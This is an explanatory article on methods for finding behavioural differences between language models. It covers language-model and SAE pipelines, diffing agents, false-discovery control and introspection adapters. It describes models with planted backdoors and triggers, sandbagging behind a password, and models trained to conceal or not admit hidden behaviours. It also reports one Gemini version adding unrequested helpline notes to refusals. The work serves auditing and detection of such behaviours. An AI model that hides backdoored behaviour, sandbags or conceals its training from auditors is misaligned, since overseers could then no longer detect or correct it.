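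Replacing the model names with a placeholder puts "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" in the same cluster, so the pipeline can count how often each model is the more verbose one. If the names stayed in, the two descriptions might end up in separate clusters, and each cluster would look like a consistent pattern. The pipeline discards a cluster if the leading model accounts for less than 65% of its differences.

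This rule removes many chance differences, which should split about evenly between the models, but it would also remove some real ones. For example, if a new version of a model wrote longer answers about code and shorter ones about everything else, the two changes could cancel out within a cluster about length. An auditor who suspects such a pattern could run the pipeline separately on each type of prompt.

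### A pipeline that counts features

The SAE pipeline comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It passes the two models' answers through a third model, the reader, and an SAE breaks the reader's activations into features. The pipeline doesn't examine the internals of the two models being compared. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader and an existing SAE with about 65,000 features.

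For each answer, the pipeline records which features were active on at least one token. For each feature, it then calculates the share of each model's answers in which the feature was active and subtracts one share from the other. If a feature for clarifying questions is active in 30% of A's answers and 10% of B's, the difference is 20 percentage points. The pipeline keeps the features with the largest differences, up to 200. A language model is given ten texts in which a feature was active and ten in which it wasn't, and labels the feature again. It then combines the labels into a short list of hypotheses.

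With this method, Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models of the time on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the prompt 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. For example, one prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 replied that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket and answered several possible readings. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to coding problems showed structured thinking 19 points more often when the team told it that it was being evaluated.

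Jiang and colleagues report that their pipeline found larger differences on average than language-model pipelines modelled on VibeCheck, and that generating hypotheses with language models alone used two to eight times as many tokens as their pipeline did. Their pipeline saves the most tokens when comparing many models, because it can process each model's answers once and reuse the features in every comparison. However, the judge measured the differences on the same answers used to generate the hypotheses, so the reported differences may be too large.

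On texts with a known difference, the SAE had no clear advantage over asking GPT-5 directly. The team had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot answers in 13 tones, and also compared film descriptions from different genres. GPT-5 rated how closely the SAE's top five features matched the true difference, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. The average was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. When the team showed GPT-5 both sets of texts and asked for the main difference, its answers scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres.

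Kempf and colleagues changed this pipeline before testing it. The original showed the reader only the answers, but the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. They therefore showed the reader the prompt as well, while still counting only features that were active in the answer. They also raised the number of hypotheses from 10 to 40, which is closer to the number the language-model pipeline produces.

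### What the two pipelines found

Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge for both pipelines. For each hypothesis and each held-out prompt, it chose the answer that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. The answers weren't labelled by model. Kempf and colleagues report each hypothesis's frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge chose an answer, and accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the model named in the hypothesis.

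One comparison was between Qwen 2.5 7B and a model organism, a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice. This kind of training can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. Both pipelines found the harmful advice. The language-model pipeline's hypothesis had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 held-out prompts. Most WildChat prompts give a model little opportunity to give dangerous advice, so a low frequency is expected and doesn't make the finding unimportant. The accuracy is also uncertain because it is based on only 17 cases. If the true accuracy were 84%, the judge would still be right on all 17 about one time in twenty.

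The SAE pipeline's hypothesis described advice that is potentially harmful or goes against common practice, often in the form of a simplified or overconfident solution. It had 96.5% accuracy and a frequency of 17.2%, about five times that of the narrower hypothesis. The models and prompts were the same, so the difference in frequency must come from the wording. The broader hypothesis covers harmless overconfident answers as well as dangerous ones. The frequency of a hypothesis therefore can't be read as the rate of harmful advice.

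Only the language-model pipeline reported that the fine-tuned model writes much shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues measured an average of 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. The SAE pipeline may have missed this large difference because it records whether a feature appears anywhere in an answer, and a short answer doesn't necessarily contain any feature that a long one lacks. Longer answers also give every feature more chances to appear, so some features may have been more common in the original model's answers only because those answers were longer.

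The language-model pipeline also reported that the fine-tuned model makes up facts more often, with 71.3% accuracy and a frequency of 39.1%. This result is harder to trust because the judge's instructions forbid outside knowledge. The judge could detect an answer that contradicts the prompt or itself, but it had no proper way to check a date or a medical claim. An auditor would need to check a sample of the answers against reliable sources.

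The team also compared two versions of a commercial model in which nobody had planted a difference, the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. The pipelines reported that the preview uses more tables and headings, while the stable version writes more continuous, conversational prose. The team then searched the answers and found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations in 5.2% and 11.1%. The SAE pipeline reported the increase in mathematical notation directly. The language-model pipeline captured this only indirectly, by reporting that the stable version lacked advanced formatting.

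Hypotheses about the Gemini versions were less accurate on average, at 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the SAE pipeline, where chance is 50%. In the comparisons with model organisms, both pipelines averaged above 87%. Differences between two releases of a commercial model are probably subtler than those that researchers deliberately train into a small one. The judge's instructions may also have lowered accuracy, because the judge must apply four tie-breaking rules before answering "neither", which pushes it to choose an answer on slight evidence. An auditor comparing two releases should expect results closer to the Gemini figures and check each hypothesis's own accuracy before using it.

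### The same difference in two wordings

The pipelines differ most clearly in how abstractly they describe a difference. Three language models rated every hypothesis for abstraction from 1 (single words or punctuation) to 5 (broad tendencies). In each comparison, the language-model pipeline's hypotheses averaged between 3.8 and 4.3, and the SAE pipeline's averaged between 2.4 and 3.5. The table pairs shortened hypotheses about similar behaviour.

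| Difference | Language-model pipeline | SAE pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice (fine-tuned Qwen) | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice (abstraction 5.0) | Uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions (3.3) |
| Tables (Gemini preview) | Uses tables to present structured information (3.0) | Uses more table syntax, specifically the pipe and hyphen characters (1.3) |
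| Structure (Gemini preview) | Structures answers with headings and distinct sections (3.0) | Uses more header symbols and bulleted or numbered lists, especially in technical contexts (2.7) |

Both ways of describing the tables are useful. "Uses tables" is easier to understand, but a programmer can search for the pipe and hyphen characters the other wording mentions. The two hypotheses had almost the same accuracy, at 96.5% and 95.7%.

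The SAE pipeline's hypothesis about harmful advice is more of a problem because it combines a claim about harmfulness with one about connecting words. The judge put its accuracy at 91.1%, but that score may mostly reflect whether the advice was harmful. The fine-tuned model writes about a seventh as much text, so it probably uses fewer connecting words in total. Perhaps the feature was active on such words inside harmful sentences, and the labelling step treated them as part of the pattern. An auditor should test the two claims in a hypothesis like this separately.

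Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that compares the probabilities the two models give to the next token. It takes an answer from one model and calculates, at each position,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{H_1 + H_2}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ. $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the models' entropies, which are high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Dividing by them gives higher scores to positions where the models strongly prefer different tokens than to positions where both are uncertain. At the highest-scoring positions, the team had each model continue the text 20 times, then had a language model describe the continuations.

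Most of the differences found were in formatting. In one answer to a maths question, the Gemini preview began a formula with two dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the stable version used one in all 20. This changes the formula's layout but not the mathematics. Such details could help someone whose software processes the answers, but they reveal little about how the models treat users.

### Comparing probabilities on existing text

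Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) also compare probabilities in *BehaviorBox*, but on text that neither model wrote. They ran pairs of models over about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and recorded the probability each model gave to each word in context. They aimed to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than the other.

BehaviorBox represents each word by 770 numbers. Of these, 768 are an embedding of the word in its context, from a separate language model called Longformer, and the other two are the probabilities that the two models under comparison assign to the word. It then trains its own SAE, with 3,000 features, on these lists of numbers. The two probabilities would have little influence among 770 numbers, so the team scaled them up to 70% of the total magnitude. Less weight made the features less consistent about which model did better, while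 much more made them group words by probability regardless of meaning.

BehaviorBox collects up to 50 of the words that most strongly activate each feature. It keeps the feature if the median difference between the two models' probabilities for those words is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than about 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a label for each group of words, such as "were" after "if you", and checks the label in a second pass. Tjuatja and Neubig corrected inaccurate labels by hand and dropped groups that made no sense.

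They compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models. Perplexity is a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and OLMo had almost equal perplexities per word, at 9.86 and 9.80. Yet comparisons between the two families produced more features than comparisons between sizes or between base and chat versions. For example, Llama was better at predicting tabs and the opening quotation marks of dialogue, and OLMo was better at predicting certain HTML symbols.

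The chat version of Llama 7B had a much worse perplexity (13.91) than the base version (9.86), but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them. These included conditional "were", exclamation marks after emotional statements, and commas before names or forms of address in dialogue. The base version did better on source notes from digital libraries and on the double commas that separate entries in parish registers. Perplexity is averaged over all words, so it does not show which kinds of text the chat version had improved on.

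However, several features can describe much the same difference, so the number of features isn't a count of separate differences. Eight of the nine features on which the base version did better concern either library notes or parish registers. More than half of the features on which Llama 7B did better than OLMo 7B mention tabs. Some labels also explain little of the difference. "Descriptions of landscape features", from the comparison of two Llama sizes, had a median probability difference of 0.003 after the team removed words that didn't fit the label.

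A model may give a word a higher probability in existing text without using it more often in the text it generates. To check for this, Tjuatja and Neubig had the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama and OLMo generate 500 texts each without a prompt, then counted eight strings that the features had pointed to. Six were significantly more frequent in the expected model's texts. One of the two exceptions was "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", which appeared in none of the texts. In a larger sample of 5,000 texts, it appeared 20 times in Llama's texts and never in OLMo's.

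BehaviorBox can find differences like this one, which reading answers is likely to miss. A describer with a thousand answers from each model would probably see "to-morrow" in only a few, if any. BehaviorBox can use every occurrence in 80 million words of existing text, and it can detect a difference in probability too small to change most answers. But it covers only differences in how well the models predict the chosen text. It wouldn't show that a model had started to give risky financial advice unless the text contained such advice, and even then a higher probability would be only indirect evidence.

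### Which method suits which question

An auditor can choose a method by the question and by the access available:

| Question | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model's advice, tone or length changed? | Language-model pipeline | Answers from both models |
| Which words, symbols or formats have changed? | SAE pipeline | Answers from both models, and a reader model with an SAE |
| Which differences go with users' preferences? | VibeCheck | Answers and preference ratings |
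| How well does one model do in a subject? | Report Cards | That model's answers to questions in the subject |
| What kinds of text does one model predict better? | BehaviorBox | Both models' probabilities for existing text |

For a new release, it makes sense to run both pipelines that Kempf and colleagues tested, since each reported something that the other missed or showed only indirectly. If only one can be run, the language-model pipeline is the better default, because its hypotheses are easier to understand and a larger share of them passed the judge's check against the answers they came from. The SAE pipeline is more attractive when there are many models to compare. If a program can count something directly, such as length or tables, the report should use that count instead of the judge's figure.

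Kempf and colleagues warn that nobody has tested these methods thoroughly enough to use them alone in a safety audit. Methods that use the models' internals also need more testing, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents one as a first step that needs rigorous validation.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of pipeline. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female, and neither pipeline found the assumption, because the WildChat prompts rarely brought it out. An auditor of a model for banks or hospitals should therefore add banking or medical prompts to a general set.

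## Letting an agent choose the prompts

An auditor can add banking prompts to a general set after suspecting that two models differ on banking, but a difference nobody suspects has to show up in the general set, which will probably miss it if it is rare. Suppose two models behave differently on one prompt in 10,000. A random set of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such prompt, and a pipeline that looks for recurring patterns would discard a single odd answer as noise. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares finding rare behaviours introduced by training to finding a needle in a haystack. Standard evaluations often miss these behaviours, and users come across them after release.

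The alternative is to let an agent, a language model that works in a loop and can use tools, write the prompts. It reads both models' answers and decides what to ask next, so if one answer looks odd, it can write ten similar prompts to see whether the oddity recurs. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team builds such an agent, called a diffing agent, which acts as both describer and judge.

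### How the agent works

The agent starts with one seed prompt and written instructions to assume that the two models are identical (the null hypothesis). It is to reject this only at the 5% significance level, meaning on evidence that identical models would produce less than 5% of the time. The instructions also include warnings that the same model answers differently each time, that small samples often show patterns that larger ones don't, and that the agent will tend to look for confirming evidence.

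A run has four stages:

1. The agent sends the seed prompt to both models, then tries prompts on other subjects. It can request up to five answers at a time from each model, which shows how much each model varies by itself.
2. When a pattern emerges, the agent writes it down as a hypothesis and tries it on different prompts, including ones where it might fail.
3. If the hypothesis holds up, the agent runs several final checks.
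4. The agent reports the hypothesis, or reports that it found no difference.

The agent has 10 turns to do all of this. Its hypothesis must describe what the difference is and when it occurs, hold across several prompts, and be interesting to a researcher. The final report includes the counts that support the hypothesis, for example that a trait appeared in all five of Model A's answers and none of Model B's.

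The agent sees the models' answers but not the reasoning they produce beforehand. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the agent will probably miss a difference that appears only after several exchanges. It has no tool for calculating statistics, so it must judge for itself whether its evidence meets the 5% level.

The team ran the agent 50 times, each time from a different seed prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the seeds, which range from a haiku about a rainy Monday to instructions for hot-wiring a Honda Civic.

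### What it found in released models

The team compared three pairs of Google's Gemini models. When asked for a short story about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes and often named them Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about men and women with varied names. A describer that reads one answer from each model per prompt could easily miss this, because a single hero called Elias Thorne isn't odd. The repetition only shows up across several stories, which the agent could get by asking again with different professions.

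Another finding was that when Gemini 2.5 Pro refused requests for help with weapons or severe violence, it often added the number of a suicide helpline, even though the prompts didn't mention self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro refused briefly and offered crisis resources only when the prompt mentioned self-harm.

In a third case, the prompt contained Python code with missing indentation. Gemini 3 Flash spotted the error, but Gemini 2.5 Flash concluded there was none. The agent attributed this to the older model treating a single line break as a space, as the formatting language Markdown does. Anyone can check the difference by sending both models the code. The explanation is harder to check because it is a claim about how the model processes the prompt, and the agent saw only the models' answers.

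The team had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose these examples from the nearly 50 findings that the 50 runs produced, taking the three most interesting for each pair of models. The examples therefore show the agent at its best, and a typical finding may be less interesting or less reliable. The team reports that the findings hold up to spot checks, but doesn't say how many it checked or how many passed.

### Tests with planted behaviours

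To find out how often the agent is right, the team gave one of two otherwise identical models a hidden instruction. Each instruction combined a trigger with one of three behaviours: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e" or writing in British English. Some of the seven triggers were much rarer than others. For example, all 50 seed prompts were in English, but four mentioned an animal and none contained a spelling error.

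A permanent instruction might change answers to prompts without the trigger, so another language model checked each prompt and added the instruction only to those with the trigger. The team also told the model never to reveal its instructions, since the agent could otherwise just ask for them.

A language model then scored each finding, giving up to 0.5 for the trigger and up to 0.5 for the behaviour. It gave 0.25 for a narrower version of either. For example, if the trigger was any mention of an animal, a finding about prompts that discuss cats would get 0.25 for the trigger.

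A description can earn a full score without being exact. In one case, the planted instruction was to reply in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent reported that Model A replied in French to English prompts shorter than about 175 characters and in English to those longer than about 180. This earned the full score of 1, with 0.5 for the trigger and 0.5 for the behaviour. The estimate is good, since 30 English words take up roughly 175 characters, but a prompt of 35 very short words could also fit into 175 characters, and the agent's rule would then predict the wrong language.

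In one partly successful case, the instruction was to use British English whenever the prompt was in English. The agent reported that Model A used British spelling whenever it generated text, even when the task was to copy American text exactly. The agent scored 0.5 for the behaviour but only 0.25 for the trigger, because it hadn't mentioned the language of the prompt. It had little reason to try another language, since every seed was in English.

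The agent was much better at identifying the changed behaviour than at identifying its trigger. The team cautions that this may only reflect its choice of triggers and behaviours, but there is reason to expect it more generally, because one prompt can meet several triggers at once. For example, the seed prompt "Write a polite but firm email declining a job offer" is in English, has fewer than 30 words and is a command, so it meets three of the seven triggers. A single reply in French reveals the behaviour, but to identify the trigger, the agent also has to try a long prompt, a question and a prompt in another language.

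*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) makes this kind of contrast part of the search. A language model receives the prompts that a suspect model processes most and least unusually, compared with a reference model, and proposes a trigger and a behaviour. It then tests this hypothesis on new prompts that should set off the behaviour and on similar prompts that lack the suspected trigger. A diffing agent could also use similar prompts without the trigger, since writing them requires no access to a model's internals.

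The planted tests may also mark real differences as wrong. In one run, the trigger was a spelling error, but the agent reported instead that Model A wouldn't identify itself as Gemini. This scored 0, but the difference could be real. For example, the instruction to keep secrets could have made the model less likely to reveal its identity.

The agent did worse on a model changed by training. Like both of Kempf and colleagues' pipelines, it missed that the Gemma model treats its user as female, though it reported other differences that seemed true. A reader of the post had a similar experience with *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours. Diffing agents picked up side effects of the models' training.

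### What the second model adds

An agent could also audit one model by itself and look for anything unusual. The team compared the two approaches using nearly identical instructions. It needed subtler behaviours for this test, because an auditor with one model had often noticed the earlier ones. The three new behaviours were writing answers about 10% longer, writing formulas in the opposite way to the model's usual one, and indenting Python code in the opposite way to its usual one. The team planted them by having the model rewrite its own answers to show the behaviour, changing as little else as possible.

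The diffing agent almost always scored higher. In one test, the model changed its Python indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent reported that Model A indents by four spaces and Model B by two, which earned 0.5 for the behaviour and nothing for the trigger. This finding is too broad, because the two models should indent alike when the prompt doesn't mention an animal. Perhaps the agent's coding prompts happened to involve animals, as many programming exercises do.

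The auditor with one model scored 0 in the same test. It reported that the model reused a few names in its stories, such as Barnaby for cats and dogs and Elias for vampires and chefs. This may well be true, but it is unrelated to indentation. Two-space and four-space indentation are both common in Python, so an auditor that sees only one model has no reason to find either suspicious. The diffing agent can compare the model with the original, and it can ignore the names because both models presumably reuse them.

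The scoring favours the diffing agent because it gives no credit for finding a real oddity that the team didn't plant. The result supports using a second model when the change is small and a suitable earlier version is available, as is usual when a developer updates a model. It doesn't show that a second model is needed to find conspicuous behaviours.

A second model doesn't remove the need for enough data, however. If the lengths of a model's answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 20%, detecting a 10% difference reliably takes about 60 answers from each model, and five from each would usually not be enough.

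### What an auditor gives up without a fixed set

An agent can search more widely than a fixed prompt set allows, but its results are harder to repeat. Both the agent and the models pick words partly at random, so two runs from the same seed can end up on different subjects. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of automated auditors, finds that what they elicit from a model can depend on the context they are given. The study analyses each combination of auditor and target model separately because their conversations can differ greatly. Whoever runs the audit should therefore run the agent many times and save every prompt and answer. Others can then resend the same prompts, even if a new search would produce different ones.

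Like SLED's descriptions of classifiers, an agent's results can't show how often a difference occurs in normal use. That depends on how often users' prompts meet the condition and how often the difference appears when they do. The agent can estimate only the second rate, and only for prompts it wrote itself, often because they seemed likely to show the difference. If Gemini 3 Flash names the hero Elias Thorne in five out of five stories about brave professionals, we still don't know how often users ask for such stories. An auditor can estimate how often the difference occurs in normal use by testing the agent's hypothesis on a random sample of real prompts, as Kempf and colleagues did with theirs.

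The same problem arises when an agent finds no difference. If a difference appears on none of 500 randomly chosen prompts, an auditor can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 0.6% of such prompts. If an agent stops after 10 turns without finding a difference, the auditor can't calculate a limit like this, because the agent's prompts aren't a random sample.

### Separating the search from the checking

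The same agent proposes a hypothesis, chooses the prompts that test it and decides whether it passed. If the agent checks one set of answers for 20 unrelated traits, about one should pass a 5% test by chance. Google DeepMind reports few false positives when the two models were identical, but expects that using separate agents to search and check would reduce false positives substantially.

With a fixed prompt set, the auditor only needs to hold back some data for the checks. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) splits the data by prompt, so that all answers to a given prompt fall on the same side of the split. An agent that chooses its own prompts has no fixed set to split, so it needs new prompts for the checks.

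In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such checks help, although their agents examined one model at a time. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In the basic version, an investigator agent used all its queries to search and judged its own findings. In a second version, it used half its queries to search and the other half to run new tests of what it had found, and a statistical rule then removed the weaker findings.

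The team tried to replicate every reported finding with 100 further queries. It used the results to estimate the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The table gives averages per run.

| Method | Text: reported | Text: replicated | Text: false discovery rate | Images: reported | Images: replicated | Images: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
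| Agent judges its own findings | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.27 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Agent with separate tests | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | below 0.01 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.01 |

(The first row's false discovery rates are lower than the shares that failed to replicate, because the estimate allows for real effects too small to confirm with 100 queries.)

Separate tests removed most of the false findings, but also removed about a quarter of the replicated findings on text and a third on images. Some of the improvement comes from the stricter statistical rule, so the table doesn't show how much new queries would help without that rule.

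DISCO, the team's own method, avoids most of this loss by testing hypotheses during the search. Each hypothesis starts with a score of 1. After each batch of new queries, a statistical test gives a p-value $p$, which is small when the results would be unlikely if the hypothesis were false. DISCO then multiplies the score by $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the user sets in advance. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, so three such batches raise it to 125. A p-value of 0.5 lowers the score by about 30%.

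At the end, DISCO reports the $k$ hypotheses with the highest scores, where $k$ is the largest number for which all of them reach

$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of hypotheses tested and $\alpha$ is the false discovery rate the user will accept, apart from a correction that DISCO makes to it. If the agent has tested 20 hypotheses and $\alpha$ is 0.1, it can report five of them only if each scores at least 40. The agent needs stronger evidence as it tests more hypotheses, a protection that Google DeepMind's agent lacks.

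The same approach should work for comparing two models, with the null hypothesis that both show a trait equally often. But Madras and colleagues warn that a finding may not hold for prompts generated in a different way. So even with a low false discovery rate, a hypothesis still needs to be tested on prompts from real users.

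## Describing a difference from weights and activations

An agent can find a difference only if one of its prompts brings it out. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with behaviours that ordinary prompts almost never trigger. One, a version of the open model Qwen3 8B, brings basketball into its answers only when the user's message starts with "Your SEP code is 432". If the user then asks whether language models are smart, it compares them to NBA stars. With a different code, or none, it answers normally. An auditor is very unlikely to guess that opening or find it in a random sample of real prompts. But the training that caused the behaviour also changed the model's weights, so an auditor who has the weights can look there. Most commercial models' weights aren't public, so auditing them this way requires the developer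 to run the audit or grant access.

### Asking the model itself

The obvious first step is to ask the changed model how it differs from the original. Goel and colleagues asked 100 models, each trained on its own hidden topic, "What topic were you trained on?" One language model turned each reply into a guess, and another rated how close the guess came to the true topic on a five-point scale. The average rating for versions of Qwen3 4B was 1.21, and asking 20 varied questions raised it only to 1.38.

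Models also describe their ordinary decisions badly. One way to test this is to ask a model for a counterfactual explanation, an edit to an input that would change its own answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application with an income of 25,000 but would approve it at 30,000. If models could report such thresholds, an auditor could ask two models for theirs and compare them. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that the edits usually change the model's answer but are far larger than necessary, as if the loan model had proposed an income of 80,000. When the team asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models typically changed too little to alter the answer, so neither kind of edit shows where the threshold lies.

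*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tested seven models on six datasets and found that all but one could consistently produce edits meant to change their own answers. But a model's answer to the edited input depended heavily on whether its original answer and the instruction to edit were still in the conversation. An auditor should therefore test each edit in a new conversation. Even if the edit changes the answer there, it may not show what the original decision was based on, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also compares the edited words with the evidence that human annotators marked.

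These studies concern single answers. A model that describes its own fine-tuning has a harder task, because it would have to compare itself with an earlier version that it can't consult.

### Training an adapter to describe a change

Goel and colleagues' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer such questions correctly. The method needs many models whose changes are already known. The team started from one original model and fine-tuned thousands of versions of it, each on conversations that showed an interest in a different topic. Each version $M_i$ then has a question $q_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$. The team trained a single adapter $A$ on all of them by minimising

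$$L(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q_i).$$

Here $M_i \oplus A$ is version $i$ with the adapter added, and $P$ is the probability that this combination assigns to the correct answer. Only the adapter changes during training. It could memorise the topic if it were trained on a single version, but training uses thousands of versions and always the same question, so the adapter has to make the answer depend on each version's weights. To audit a new fine-tuned version of the same original, an auditor adds the adapter and asks the question, so the audited model itself acts as the describer.

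The team tested DIT in two settings. In the first, each version had a hidden topic behind a three-digit code, as in the basketball example. The team used 4,660 versions for training and 100 for testing. In the second, it fine-tuned each version on 100 news stories that a language model had expanded from one headline, for instance about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The stories never included the headline, and the adapter had to make the model state it. The team used 8,760 of these versions for training and 100 for testing. The table gives average scores on the five-point scale.

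| | Topics, Qwen3 4B | Topics, Gemma 3 4B | Headlines, Qwen3 4B | Headlines, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| No adapter, direct question | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On hidden topics, DIT did about as well as a language model given the answers to 20 questions that each began with the secret code. So the adapter compensates for the missing code, at least for finding the topic. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, with scores of 4.66 and 4.58, although its training included no such triggers.

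For headlines, the team also asked each version to write a short news story and had another model summarise it. This is a strong alternative because it used the same request the version had seen in fine-tuning, which an auditor wouldn't normally know. DIT still scored higher. The stories contained details that weren't in the headline, and the summaries sometimes kept them.

The table also shows the method's main limit. Each adapter works on the kind of change it was trained on, but on the other kind it does little better than a direct question. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the adapters' narrow training data. A real update changes many things at once, and an adapter that can only name a favourite topic would miss most of them.

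DIT also couldn't find the triggers. When the team trained the adapter to state the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got all 100 test cases wrong for each of five models. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 cases, so the adapter did no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues suggest that to reveal a topic, a model only has to start showing the behaviour, whereas to reveal a code it would have to work backwards from whatever recognises the code. Google DeepMind's diffing agent likewise identified behaviours much better than triggers, though it saw only the models' answers. An auditor may therefore learn that a model has a hidden behaviour involving basketball without learning what triggers it.

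### More behaviours and a preference stage

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extend DIT to larger models and a much wider range of changes. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.3 70B as the original. They fine-tuned 682 versions in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging (hiding an ability) | 28 | Gets maths questions right only when given a password |
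| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless quirks |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time |
| Fixed rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

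The supervised objective is the same as DIT's, except that each version comes with several general questions, such as whether it has unusual characteristics that appear only with certain prompts. The correct answer is a first-person description of the version's behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. To try to stop the adapter from exploiting accidental signs of fine-tuning, Shenoy and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with ordinary conversations or with examples in which a similar trigger didn't produce the behaviour, depending on the category. For the rare quirks, only 6–15% of the fine-tuning examples showed the quirk.

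A preference stage follows the supervised training and is meant to reduce invented reports. The team applied the adapter to held-out versions, collected several reports from each, and had a judge score their accuracy from 1 to 10. It then paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower. Other pairs matched the true description with a description of an unrelated behaviour. The team then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better report in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

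With this stage, the audited models named their planted behaviour more often, both in the training categories and in models of a different kind. Shenoy and colleagues think DPO helps by suppressing invented behaviours. That fits the result, but the comparison counts correct reports and doesn't measure how models answer when they have no planted behaviour to report. The team says invented reports remain common.

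Larger models benefited more from the adapter. When the adapter received only supervised training, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for Qwen3 0.6B to 77.3% for Qwen3 14B. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so the increase wasn't simply due to larger models describing themselves more readily. The adapter hadn't been trained on the behaviours tested, but they came from the same categories as its training examples.

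Results on unfamiliar kinds of models were much lower. In another experiment with Qwen3 14B, the team varied the number of training categories from one to seven. The share of reports that were correct rose from 20.5% to 64.4% on models within the training categories. On a separate collection of models built by other researchers, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped rising. Results on unfamiliar kinds of models are the better guide for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect.

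The mix of categories matters as well as their number. When the training set for Llama 3.3 70B included the harmless roles, the average share of correct reports about harmful behaviours in that separate collection fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that seeing so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to produce a harmful description. If so, a report depends on what was common in the adapter's training as well as on the model under audit.

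The team also tested whether an adapter can reveal behaviours that the original model already had. It trained new adapters on two models with hidden behaviours, using each as the original model, but did not train the adapters to report those behaviours. The models reported them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. A model's report may therefore describe something that the original model also does. An auditor looking only for differences can add the adapter to the original model too and set aside whatever both models report.

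### What counts as a success on AuditBench

The separate collection was *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it. Each behaviour appears in four models because the team combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

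An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions one of these models and can use one extra tool. It doesn't have the original model for comparison. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. The agent does this 16 times for each model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 59% of runs when it used an introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. However, *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for a tool that needs no internals, in which a second language model writes many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Shenoy and colleagues may have taken their comparison from an earlier set of results. With 896 runs per tool, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to say that the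 adapter matches the best prompting tool. Both are clearly better than chat alone, which succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

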